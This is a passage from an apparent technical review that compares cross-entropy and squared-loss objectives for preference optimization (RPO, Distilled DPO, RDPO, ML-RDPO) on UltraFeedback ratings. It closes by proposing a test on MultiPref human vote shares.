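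Viano and colleagues also trained policies with both losses on the same scores, GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the policies' responses with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RPO, which uses cross-entropy on labels computed from the ratings, came first in only one of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Distilled DPO, which fits the rating differences with squared loss, came first in none. This is weak evidence for cross-entropy.

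RDPO was the best method overall and came first in three comparisons. With Viano and colleagues' settings, its loss is −log σ(Δ − g), which is the margin loss from the previous section with the rating difference g as the margin. A squared version, (Δ − g − 1/2)², did worse on average.

Distilled DPO and IPO both needed a learning rate ten times lower than most of the other methods, which fits the squared loss's larger gradients. But ML-RDPO, another of Viano and colleagues' methods, complicates that explanation. It adds DPO's loss to (Δ − g)²/(2V), where V is the assumed variance of the ratings. They chose V = 0.01, so the squared term has a weight of 50 and the minimum lies within 0.01 of g. ML-RDPO therefore has almost the same target as Distilled DPO, yet it came first in two comparisons, apparently at the standard learning rate. Differences in tuning may account for much of the performance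 gap between methods whose formulas look quite different.

In both studies, the fractional labels came from models and took one fixed value per pair. Human vote shares vary from panel to panel and often equal 0 or 1, where the losses differ most. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two losses on the same human vote shares. MultiPref has four raters per pair, so one could use it to train the same reward model with cross-entropy on the shares, squared loss on centred shares and squared loss on repaired log-odds. One could then convert each Δ to a probability with its own formula and check the predictions against votes from new raters.
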